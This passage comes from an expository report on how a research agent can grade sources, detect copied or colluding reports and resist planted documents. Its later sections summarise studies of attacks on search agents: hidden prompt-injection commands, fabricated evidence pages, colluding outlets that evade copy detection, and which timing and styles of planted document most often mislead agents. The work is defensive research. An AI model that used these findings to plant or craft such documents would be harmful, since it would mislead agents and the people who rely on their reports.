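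Familiar names have a similar influence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news stories about 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes it strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The smaller models generally had weaker preferences.

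Instructions to look for a specific quality were more effective. When choosing between sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. By analogy, a model grading sources should probably be told to check access, motive and age rather than to be impartial, although choosing a seller is much simpler than judging a witness.

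Some of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health but only 19% of the time for papers about computer vision. The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones Schuster and colleagues tested had to answer without reasoning step by step. Newer models may respond differently.

### Why a page's appearance is weak evidence

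If a model grades a page only by reading it, nearly all its evidence comes from the publisher. A formal tone, a logo and a list of references are easy to imitate. Suppose 90% of genuine research institutes and 80% of fake ones have professional-looking websites. A professional look then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, and barely changes the odds that an institute is genuine.

A respected name doesn't guarantee that a report is reliable. Disinformation often invokes reputable sources to seem more believable, as Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2026) note in *Credibility as a double-edged sword*. Models can also fail to recognize that two names belong to the same source. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was shown under its name, but in only 53% when it was shown under its genuine X handle. The researchers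 warn that attackers could exploit such gaps by impersonating known brands. Models also reacted differently when an outlet's age was given as a founding year rather than as the equivalent number of years.

Better evidence comes from outside the page. The agent can check whether later events confirmed or refuted the source's earlier reports, and whether independent organisations refer to it. If it finds nothing, it should grade the source F, regardless of how the page looks.

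### What courts keep out

A system can give a poorly graded document little weight or exclude it. Courts do both, through their decisions on weight and admissibility.

The best-known exclusion in the US federal rules of evidence covers hearsay, a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. The main objection is that the opposing lawyer can't question the speaker about what they saw, how well they remember it and whether they are sincere. If someone offered the Norvale newspaper article to prove that production stopped, both the workers' words and the journalist's account of them would be hearsay. The court would admit the article for that purpose only if an exception covered each of them.

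The hearsay rule has many exceptions, most of them for circumstances that make a lie or a mistake less likely. One covers statements that people make while still under the stress of a startling event. Another covers business records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice, unless the circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy. If a speaker is unavailable, the court may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Whether the rule applies also depends on the purpose of the evidence. A party could use the newspaper article to show that the allegation was public, perhaps to explain why the operator issued a denial, without using it to prove the stoppage.

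Courts also exclude expert testimony that rests on an unreliable method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), families argued that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine the reasoning behind scientific testimony before admitting it. Judges may consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has passed peer review, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it, as well as its error rate and the standards that control its use.

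Rule 702 now requires a party offering expert testimony to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. It must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The expert's qualifications alone aren't enough. The Norvale page that claims the plant switched to generators would have trouble meeting these conditions, because a title such as "engineering institute" doesn't show what anyone measured or how.

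### Whether a retrieval filter should exclude or grade

A common defence of exclusion is that jurors give weak evidence too much weight. Whether exclusion helps depends on how much they overweight the evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and a second-hand report has a likelihood ratio of 2. A juror who weighs the report correctly moves from 50% to 67%, so one who never hears it stays 17 points too low. A juror who treats the ratio as 10 reaches 91%, which is 24 points too high, so exclusion would have done less harm. But a juror who treats the ratio as 3 reaches 75%, which is only 8 points too high, so hearing the report was better. In this example, exclusion does less harm only if the juror treats the ratio as more than 5.

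Excluding weak reports also loses more evidence as their number grows. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8, which raises a probability of 50% to 89%. A filter that discards each report as too weak leaves the estimate at 50%.

Another defence is that exclusion encourages people to find better evidence. A lawyer who can't use a second-hand account has a reason to bring the witness to court. This argument applies fairly well to a research agent, which could be required to try to fetch the original before relying on a copy or summary. ICD 206's preference for the most original source has a similar effect.

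Some legal systems exclude less evidence. In England and Wales, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 stopped civil courts from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay, and instead lists considerations for weighing it. These include whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the event, whether it passed through several people, and whether anyone had a motive to conceal or misrepresent matters. The list closely resembles a source descriptor. However, judges decide most English civil cases without a jury, so the rule does not show that jurors can weigh hearsay this way.

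In a retrieval system, the filter corresponds to the judge and the model that writes the answer corresponds to the jury. The experiments on source preferences give some support to exclusion, because instructions did not reliably stop models from following repeated text or familiar names. But the filter is often a language model too, and may have the same preferences. If it admitted only official or well-known sources, it could discard the statements of the two Norvale workers, the only people in the six documents who report the stoppage from inside the plant. Leaving out the newspaper article, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, would divide the odds of a stoppage by 4.

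By default, the agent should probably exclude few pages and grade the rest. Grounds for exclusion should be easy to check without deciding who is right, such as that a page concerns a different plant. For pages of unknown origin, the agent can borrow the legal distinction between the purposes evidence may serve. It can keep the page as evidence that someone has made a claim, but give it no weight as evidence that the claim is true until it knows more about the source.

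The filter should also run after the system has made its conflict record. Otherwise, it could remove one side of a dispute before the system has recorded the disagreement. It should log what it excludes and why, so that a later step can reverse the decision. American trial lawyers similarly put the substance of excluded evidence on the record so that an appeal court can review the ruling. Filtering at this stage takes more processing than discarding pages early, and a system that retrieves thousands of pages will have to drop the least relevant ones before it makes the conflict record.

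### Grading the six Norvale documents

The grades below are based partly on each source's record. Assume the agent searches past coverage and finds that the regional newspaper's local reporting has mostly proved right, the operator's earlier statements were sometimes accurate and sometimes incomplete, and the grid data have rarely needed correction. It finds no record for the other sources.

| Document | Grade | Reason for the letter | Reason for the number |
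|---|---|---|---|
| D1, operator's denial | C4 | Full access and a mixed record, with a possible motive to deny a stoppage | Possible, but no source with a known record supports it |
| D2, newspaper article | F3 | The workers probably had access, but their record and motives are unknown | The fall in power is consistent with it, but the operator contradicts it |
| D3 and D4, rewordings | F6 | No record found for either site | No basis for a grade until the agent knows whether they did any reporting of their own |
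| D5, grid data | B2 | A routine measurement with a good record and no apparent motive to mislead | No second measurement confirms the fall, but no document disputes it |
| D6, "institute" page | F6 | A new website whose publisher and expertise are unknown | No other document mentions generators |

For D2, the letter applies to the workers, because they are the original source of the claim. The newspaper would get a B for its own reporting, and the agent should note that in the descriptor. A report graded F can still be useful evidence, as D2 is with its likelihood ratio of 4. The agent can't give D2 a 1 on the basis of D3 and D4, because they reword the article and so far provide no independent confirmation.

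For D5, the B2 rating describes how believable the power reading is, and the likelihood ratio of 8 describes how strongly a fall in power points to a stoppage. If the plant switched to its own generators, the reading would be just as accurate, but it would be much weaker evidence about production.

The agent grades D6 on its new claim, the switch to generators, and has nothing to compare that claim with. D6 could have received a 3 because its explanation agrees with both the operator's denial and the grid data, but anyone who had read those two documents could have written an explanation to fit them. D6 still has no likelihood ratio, and its grade of F6 does not mean the agent found it false.

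## Checking whether reports are independent

Three of the six Norvale documents, D2, D3 and D4, report that the plant stopped production. They may amount to three reports or only one, depending on how independent they are. If D3 and D4 only reword D2, they repeat any mistake in it.

Circular reporting occurs when a claim from one source reaches a reader by several routes and so appears to have several sources. In its strictest form, the claim returns to the people who first made it, and they mistake it for confirmation.

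### A hundred reports from one informant

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, was the informant behind the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service handled him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The WMD Commission found that the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Anyone who counted these reports separately would have found a great deal of agreement.

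The DIA did not try to establish whether Curveball was telling the truth. The branch that distributed his reports saw itself as a conduit and left validation to the analysts who read them. The analysts could check little from their desks beyond whether his account was consistent and technically plausible.

The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources". There were three informants besides Curveball, but each had supplied a single report. One was an asylum seeker who withdrew his account in 2003. Another came through an Iraqi exile group. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but failed to recall his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. The last informant described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. Nothing in the Commission's account suggests that these three copied Curveball, so they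 were not circular reporting. But the phrase obscured how much the assessment depended on Curveball. A CIA division chief who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought it "no big deal" at the time, because he assumed that other streams of reporting supported the assessment.

In December 2002, CIA officers argued about whether anything corroborated Curveball. His defenders pointed out that buildings he had described existed and that equipment American contractors had built to his design worked. A sceptical officer replied that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the location. Her point was strong, because someone who has visited a site can describe it correctly whether or not anyone makes weapons there. A correct description therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim about weapons. A workable design is also weak evidence, because it shows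 only that such a facility could exist.

Overhead images, which were independent of Curveball's reports, showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile trailers used. Analysts set this evidence aside and speculated that Iraq had built a temporary structure to deceive them.

The evidence came closest to being circular after the invasion, when troops found two trailers. In May 2003 the CIA described them as probable mobile production plants. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and picked out components like the ones he had described. This was not independent confirmation, because he was also the source of the original story. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

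### Hearsay within hearsay, and corroboration

Under Rule 805 of the US federal rules of evidence, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, courts apply the hearsay rule separately to each person a claim has passed through, such as the workers and the journalist in the Norvale newspaper article. The commentary to Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* gives the example of a hospital record in which a nurse notes what a patient said. The patient's statement could be false even if the nurse recorded it carefully.

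The commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay* explains that multiple hearsay needs an assurance of trustworthiness at each level. Retelling can weaken a report as evidence but can't strengthen it. Suppose a witness reports a stoppage 80% of the time when one has happened and 20% of the time when none has, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. A second person passes the statement on correctly 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time. The second-hand version then reports a stoppage 74% of the time when there was one and 26% of the time when there wasn't, so its ratio is 2.8. If a third person retells it with the same error rate, the ratio falls to 2.2.

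Corroboration has to come from outside the chain. In *R v Baskerville* (1916), an English appeal court required independent testimony that connects the accused with the crime. In *R v Whitehead* (1929), the court observed that if a witness could corroborate herself, she would need only to repeat her story 25 times to have 25 corroborations. Curveball's hundred reports would fail the *Baskerville* test because they were not independent. The buildings would also fail it, because they did not show that anyone was making weapons, which was the disputed act.

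This suggests that a research agent should ask whether each supporting document could be right if the first document were wrong, and whether it supports the disputed claim or only a background detail that nobody denies.

### What dependent reports are worth

Independence is a matter of degree, and for one simple case there is an exact formula. Suppose that *k* reports all estimate the same quantity, such as a plant's output. Their errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The average of the reports then has an error variance of

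σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

The average of *n* independent reports has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to work by Clemen and Winkler from 1985. For three reports:

| Correlation between errors | Calculation | Worth in independent reports |
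|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / (1 + 2 × 0) | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 / (1 + 2 × 1) | 1 |

As *k* grows, the combined worth of the reports approaches that of 1/*r* independent reports, so at a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reports are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

In the Norvale case, the agent compares D3 and D4 with D2. Assume that every name, number and quotation in the two news sites' versions also appears in the newspaper article, and that neither site mentions speaking to the workers itself. The agent then treats all three as one report. Leaving D6 aside, the calculation uses the prior odds followed by the ratios for D1, D2 and D5:

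1/4 × 2/3 × 4 × 8 = 5.33

Odds of 5.33 to 1 are a probability of 84%. An agent that gave D3 and D4 the same ratio as D2 would calculate

1/4 × 2/3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 85.3

which is a probability of 98.8%. The chance that the plant kept running drops from about one in six to about one in 86, although the agent has learned nothing new.

If the two news sites had interviewed the same workers again, the three articles would count as more than one report but fewer than three. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 1.5 reports, though it is only approximate for a yes-or-no question. The likelihood ratio of 4 raised to the power of 1.5 is 8, which brings the odds to 10.7 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

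The 84% also depends on D2 and D5 being independent. If the plant switched to its own generators, it would draw less power from the grid. If the switch briefly interrupted the machinery, it could also have led the workers to believe that production had stopped. The newspaper and the grid data would then mislead the agent for the same reason, and 84% would be too high.

### How common copies are, and whether models discount them

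Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English articles from a public archive covering 2017 to 2019. They broke the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and looked for articles from other outlets that shared most of them. They found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and would have missed many copies.

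The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant. In 52 pairs, both outlets had used the same news agency story. In 40, the outlets had the same owner, and in 22, one had licensed material such as a column. Eight pairs reproduced a press release, and in one pair, one outlet had republished the other's article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Agency stories usually carry a credit that a reader can spot, but an agent may need to look up who owns two newspapers to learn that they share articles.

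Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh a source's standing, but this does not show whether models discount repetition across different outlets. Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims about invented people, so that the models could not know the answer from training. Each model judged 80 such claims true or false after reading reports from invented outlets. In one condition, the reports came with a note that they were all reprints of a single agency story.

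| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies and the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

*Share of false claims accepted as true*

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation. Having to choose between true and false does not explain the effect for phi4, because when it could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims with one report but only 4% with three copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different weakness and accepted nearly every claim after a single report. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the test measures how far reports sway a model, not how well it detects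 lies.

The note had no reliable effect on the small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. Three copies of one story should count as one report, so acceptance should have returned to about 64%, the rate for one report. Instead it fell to zero, even for true claims. The model apparently treated the note as a warning against the claim. When "unsure" was an option, it gave that answer every time, which is more reasonable but still more sceptical than its response to a single unlabelled report.

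Gemini 2.5 Pro also relied on wording. It accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, but only 36% when the texts carried a note that they were rewrites of one story. A false note that identical copies were independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance rate. phi4 accepted claims less often when three identical texts were attributed to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News than when they were attributed to three unknown outlets (55% against 90%), perhaps because rival agencies rarely publish the same words.

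These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may discount copies better. Still, the results suggest it is risky to give a model many reprints with an explanatory note, although labelling documents by origin also helps against planted ones.

### Finding copies and removing them

The alternative is to remove the copies before the model sees them. The system groups reports into chains when they appear to derive from one another, then shows the model one report from each chain.

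Text matching is enough to identify lightly edited reprints, but it failed on articles reworded by AI. Metales and colleagues removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of 200 articles, and their detector still linked 92% of them to the originals. When three AI models each reworded the same 200 articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and number, the detector linked none of the 600 results.

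The researchers therefore looked for new information instead of shared wording. A reporter who covers an event separately usually finds another witness or figure, while someone who rewrites an article has only the details already in it. Their test extracts the names, dates, numbers and quotations from each report and calculates

novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later report

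If a later report contains ten such items and eight of them are in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The test counts any report with novelty below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event. When phi4 was also told to invent a few plausible details, the share caught fell to 74%. TF-IDF, a much older method that compares texts by their distinctive words, separated ordinary rewrites from independent reports about as well.

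Human rewriting was much harder to detect. The novelty test flagged 11 of the 63 pairs (17%) in which both articles drew on the same agency story, press release or other source. Journalists who start from a press release usually add names and figures of their own, so the article looks like separate reporting even if its central claim comes straight from the release. An agent should look for credits and phrases such as "according to a statement", and try to open the original source.

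Metales and colleagues tested the whole process on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. When phi4 was given every report, it accepted 67% of the false claims backed by ten AI-written rewrites. When it was given one report per chain, it accepted 14%, or 34% if the rewrites included invented details. For verbatim reprints, the share fell from 57% to 9%, but that result overstates the method's benefit because the same detector had found those reprints in the first place. Phi4's acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points because repetition had also been increasing its acceptance of true claims.

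Requiring a fixed number of reports for every claim performed badly in a simulated stream of news. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths. A rule that required two separate chains still let in 57% of copied lies, because a copy that the detector missed looked like a second source. Each lie had ten copies, and the detector had a 92% chance of recognising each one, so the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The two-chain rule also rejected the half of true claims that had only one source. In the Norvale case, it would reject any claim that rested on the newspaper article alone.

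### When counting each source once loses evidence

Keeping one report per source is right for pure copies, but reports can share a source without being copies. Suppose three engineers read the same pressure gauge. If the gauge is faulty, all three are wrong, but each can also misread it separately. Three matching readings make a misreading unlikely, so they are stronger evidence than one reading, though weaker than matching readings from three gauges.

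Shao and colleagues tested this situation. A hidden state is either 0 or 1, and two sources each give three reports about it. Each report has a 65% chance of being correct. The researchers varied the dependence, which is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source. At a dependence of 1, reports from the same source always agree, and at 0, their errors are independent. The prompt included all these parameters, so each of the 2,976 cases had an exact right answer.

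Suppose both states are equally likely at first and all six reports are 1. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. At a dependence of 0, all six reports count in full, so the odds are 1.86⁶, or about 41 to 1, a probability of 97.6%. At a dependence of 1, there are only two pieces of evidence, so the odds are 1.86², or 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77.5%. Counting each source once gives 77.5% in both cases, which is correct when the reports are copies but about 20 points too low when they err separately.

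The instruction in the experiment told models to use each source's earliest report and ignore its others. To measure the effect, Shao and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without it. They took the squared distance between the model's probability and the exact one, and defined the paired gain as

(error without the instruction) − (error with the instruction)

averaged over the cases. A positive gain means that the instruction brought the model closer to the right answer. In the case above, a model that correctly answers 97.6% on its own has an error of 0. If it obeys the instruction and answers 77.5%, its error is 0.201², or 0.040, and the gain is −0.040.

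Without the instruction, nearly all of Claude Opus 5.5's and GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability. With it, both models followed the rule in every case, and their average error at a dependence of 0 rose by 0.044 because the rule was wrong for those cases.

GPT-6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. At a dependence of 0, its answers matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. Luna had often repeated the starting probability regardless of the reports. The instruction moved its answers somewhat closer to the truth, a gain of 0.014, but did not make it apply the rule.

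Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule fairly consistently at every level, but whether this helped depended on the reports:

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Error of the rule itself | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with it | Paired gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | −0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | −0.0066 |
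| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | +0.0095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | +0.0302 |

Haiku tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. As the reports became more alike, this did more harm, while the rule's own error shrank. The instruction began to help somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, where the rule's error fell below Haiku's.

This table shows the exact worth of three agreeing yes-or-no reports. The formula for normally distributed errors gives 1.88 and 1.36 at the two middle levels, which is slightly too high for yes-or-no reports.

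At a dependence of 0, ranking the models by obedience alone would put Opus and Sol first and Luna last, the reverse of their ranking by how much the instruction helped. Real questions don't come with exact probabilities, but a developer can estimate the gain using questions whose answers are known. For each question, the developer squares the difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 or 0), then compares the averages with and without the instruction.

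Better instructions are also available. Using the majority of each source's reports instead of the earliest reduces the rule's expected error at a dependence of 0 from 0.045 to 0.019, because the earliest report is in the minority a third of the time when a source's reports split two to one. Shao and colleagues also tried a note saying that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount them. Across the four models and four levels, the note's largest average loss was 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less than strict counting did when the reports were copies.

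The prompt told the models exactly how dependent the reports were, which a web agent would not know. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced some of the figures with a verbal description of the dependence. Out of 998 cases, Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so every time with the original figures. A web agent has to estimate the dependence from what it can learn about how each report was produced. When reports are close rewrites of one another, counting each chain as one report is a good approximation. If two newspapers interviewed the same official separately, the agent should keep both interviews and count them together as more than one report but fewer than two.

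### When a model retrieves its own answers

An AI system can also become the origin of a circular report. Someone publishes the system's answer as an article, and the system later finds that article in a search. Druck and Smith (2026), who both work at the commercial firm Graphite Growth, simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers started with web pages that commercial AI systems had cited for 1,019 questions, most of them requests for recommendations, such as the best Twitch streamers. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the pages. The researchers then had it expand one or more of its answers into articles, which they added to the pages for the next round. For questions answered with a list, they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same things. For other questions, they counted the answers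 as collapsed when every pair they sampled said essentially the same thing. The answers had collapsed by the end of 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%). In control runs without the model's own articles, they did not collapse.

For the question about streamers, the ten answers initially differed. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in all ten or in none. One who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, and a popular one was in none. Repeated runs ended with different lists, so the agreement depended partly on which answers happened to become articles.

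In a version that replaced one page per round with an article by the model, the share of the 101 recommendation questions that had collapsed rose from about 3% at the start to 22.8% after the first replacement. At that point, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages by people. Quality explains part of this difference, since the model's articles tended to answer the question more directly. After adjustment for eight measures of quality, the model still cited its own articles about 26 percentage points more often. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model preferred its own style or its own conclusions.

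The simulations do not establish that this is already happening on the web. They included no new human writing, which might slow or prevent collapse, and they covered questions with many acceptable answers, not disputed facts. But they identify a danger for an agent that publishes its reports. If an article based on the agent's Norvale report appeared online, a later search could return it as a seventh document in favour of a stoppage. The agent can guard against the simplest case by keeping a copy of everything it publishes and running the novelty test against those copies. The test would miss an article by someone who took the agent's conclusion but added their own details.

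### Outlets that collude

All the checks so far rely on signs that one report came from another, but colluding outlets can avoid leaving any. Someone who controls two websites might publish the same false claim on both, in separately written articles that each quote a different invented witness. The articles would share no sentences and few details, so they would resemble honest, separate reporting.

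In Metales and colleagues' test on real articles, text matching and the novelty test together merged only 5 of 513 colluding pairs, about as often as they merged honest pairs by mistake. Showing phi4 one report per chain made no real difference to how often it accepted colluding lies (61%, down from 62%). The rule requiring two chains accepted 99% of these lies.

In principle, the formula for dependent reports covers this case. If one article is wrong, so is the other, so their errors have a correlation of 1 and the two articles are worth one report. But the agent can't detect that correlation from the articles themselves. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published and whether they share errors, but they did not test these signals. Careful colluders could hide their ownership and publish days apart. If two such sites each quoted an invented Norvale worker,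 and the agent gave each article a ratio of 4, the same as the newspaper's, it would multiply the odds of a stoppage by 16.

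## What a planted document does to a research agent

Colluding outlets publish documents to deceive readers, and some such documents are aimed at AI systems. A planted document is one that someone places where an AI system will retrieve it, to make the system reach a false or favoured conclusion.

Some planted documents contain commands to the model, such as a hidden instruction to recommend a product. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and a well-trained model can often recognise and refuse it. A document that only makes false statements is harder to reject, because the agent's job is to use information from web pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid either commands or false evidence in the same invisible parts of a web page. With Gemini 3 Flash, the commands succeeded in 2.3% of cases and the false evidence in 18.2%. Both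 rarely worked on the other 12 models. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes how a seller could even plant an accurate product page that closely matches a request but fails one of its requirements.

In the Norvale case, D6 would be a planted document if someone invented the switch to generators to mislead readers. It contains no commands and is consistent with the power reading. But an agent that believed it would expect the same fall in power whether or not production stopped, so the likelihood ratio of the grid data would be 1 instead of 8. The odds of a stoppage would then be 1/4 × 2/3 × 4 × 1 = 0.67. This would lower the probability from 84% to 40% and reverse the agent's conclusion.

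### One false article among thousands

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) measured how one false article affects a research agent when the truth is easy to find. The researchers generated four fictional worlds, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not know the answers from training. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions, ten times each. The models had up to 100 rounds in which they could search, getting ten titles with extracts per search, and open any article. The prompt told them to be sceptical and to compare sources. The researchers then repeated the test with one false article at the top of the first search's results.

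| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost every question wrong in both conditions.

One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million and called the lower figure a common error. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure.

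The contradiction prompted little extra research. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls (searches and opened articles) per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell, so a user could not have relied on that confidence to spot wrong answers.

People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. This test was meant to show that the questions were answerable, and it did, but it is a weak basis for comparing people with models. It used 50 questions from one world, and participants were explicitly warned that some articles might be plausible but false. Each question also appeared in both conditions, so some participants may have remembered an answer. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

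### False conclusions in long reports

The questions in *Synthetic Web* have short answers. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the search results of agents that write long reports. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a public test set, devised a false conclusion for each, and confirmed against authoritative sources that it was false. A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion. For a question about simulating catalysts, the documents described a non-existent feature of a chemistry program and claimed that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

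The researchers tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They also ran some of the tests on Google's Gemini Deep Research. Their main measure was the false-conclusion adoption rate, the share of finished reports that endorse, as their own conclusion, the falsehood that a planted document supports. A report that only mentions or refutes the falsehood does not count.

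Without planted documents, the adoption rate was 0% in all six open-source configurations. One document raised the average to 54.7%. Further documents added little, with averages of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five.

The adoption rate is the product of two shares:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a planted document × share of those where it adopted the falsehood

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted the falsehood in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. With the same model, DeerFlow retrieved one in 94% of tasks and adopted the falsehood in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks. Most of the gap between the overall rates comes from retrieval. An agent can therefore have a low overall rate because it often didn't retrieve the document, whether or not it would have judged the document well.

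Timing mattered much more than quantity. The average was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before writing. WebThinker's average rose from 27.7% for the first search to 87.7% for the last. Zhu and colleagues suggest that what the agent reads later can still outweigh an early falsehood, whereas a late one goes almost directly into the report. If D6 turned up in the Norvale agent's final search, the agent would have no searches left to look for evidence of generators.

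An early falsehood that survives may become harder to notice. Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *FORGE* that repeated summarising moved planted content out of a report's overt framing and into its factual premises. Planted pages can also influence what an agent investigates next, as in the agenda-seeding attacks described in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026).

### Style, authority and search rank

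Zhu and colleagues also varied the kind of document and the standing of the institution that supposedly published it. They meant to keep the quality of the writing the same when only the institution changed.

| Planted documents | Average of the six open-source configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from a leading institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers from a mid-level institution | 57.7% | 46% |
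| Papers from a low-authority source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog posts from a leading institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles from a leading institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts from a leading institution | 37.5% | 28% |

*Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion, with up to three planted documents per task*

In the open-source systems, looking like a paper mattered more than the institution's standing. The gap in adoption was 23.5 percentage points between papers and social media posts, and 14.8 between leading and low-authority institutions. Authority mattered more for Gemini Deep Research, where low authority cut adoption by 46 points and switching from papers to posts cut it by 26. This sensitivity to authority offers limited protection, because the leading institutions in the test were also invented.

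Search rank had almost no effect. Average adoption in the open-source systems was 66.2% with the planted documents at the top of the results, 65.5% with them spread out and 64.5% with them at the bottom. In *Synthetic Web*, a top-ranked article caused a collapse, but Shah and Ozgur only compared an article in first place with no article, so the damage could have come from its presence rather than its position. They suggest that models anchor on the first result, but present this as a hypothesis for later work. Chen and colleagues varied the position of planted pages within ten results and found no significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash.

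So a planted page probably has to be among the results an agent sees, but it doesn't have to be at the top. Rank could matter more for agents that open only one or two pages, as GPT-4o did in the example of the invented law.

The evidence on whether more planted documents have more effect is less consistent. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the attacker's product in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three, when the pages appeared to come from different kinds of source. Repeating one page had no such effect. Gemini Deep Research's adoption rate also rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, although four or five made little further difference. Both increases were in Google's models, so they may not apply to others. For these systems, at least, the colluding outlets that the independence checks cannot detect are a particular danger.

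### Recognising a falsehood and using it anyway

Zhu and colleagues planted only documents that five models with search tools had all classified as misleading, 5,933 in total. Three of these models later ran the agents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, identified each document as misleading when that was its only task, yet DeerFlow running on the same model adopted the false conclusion in 65% of its reports.

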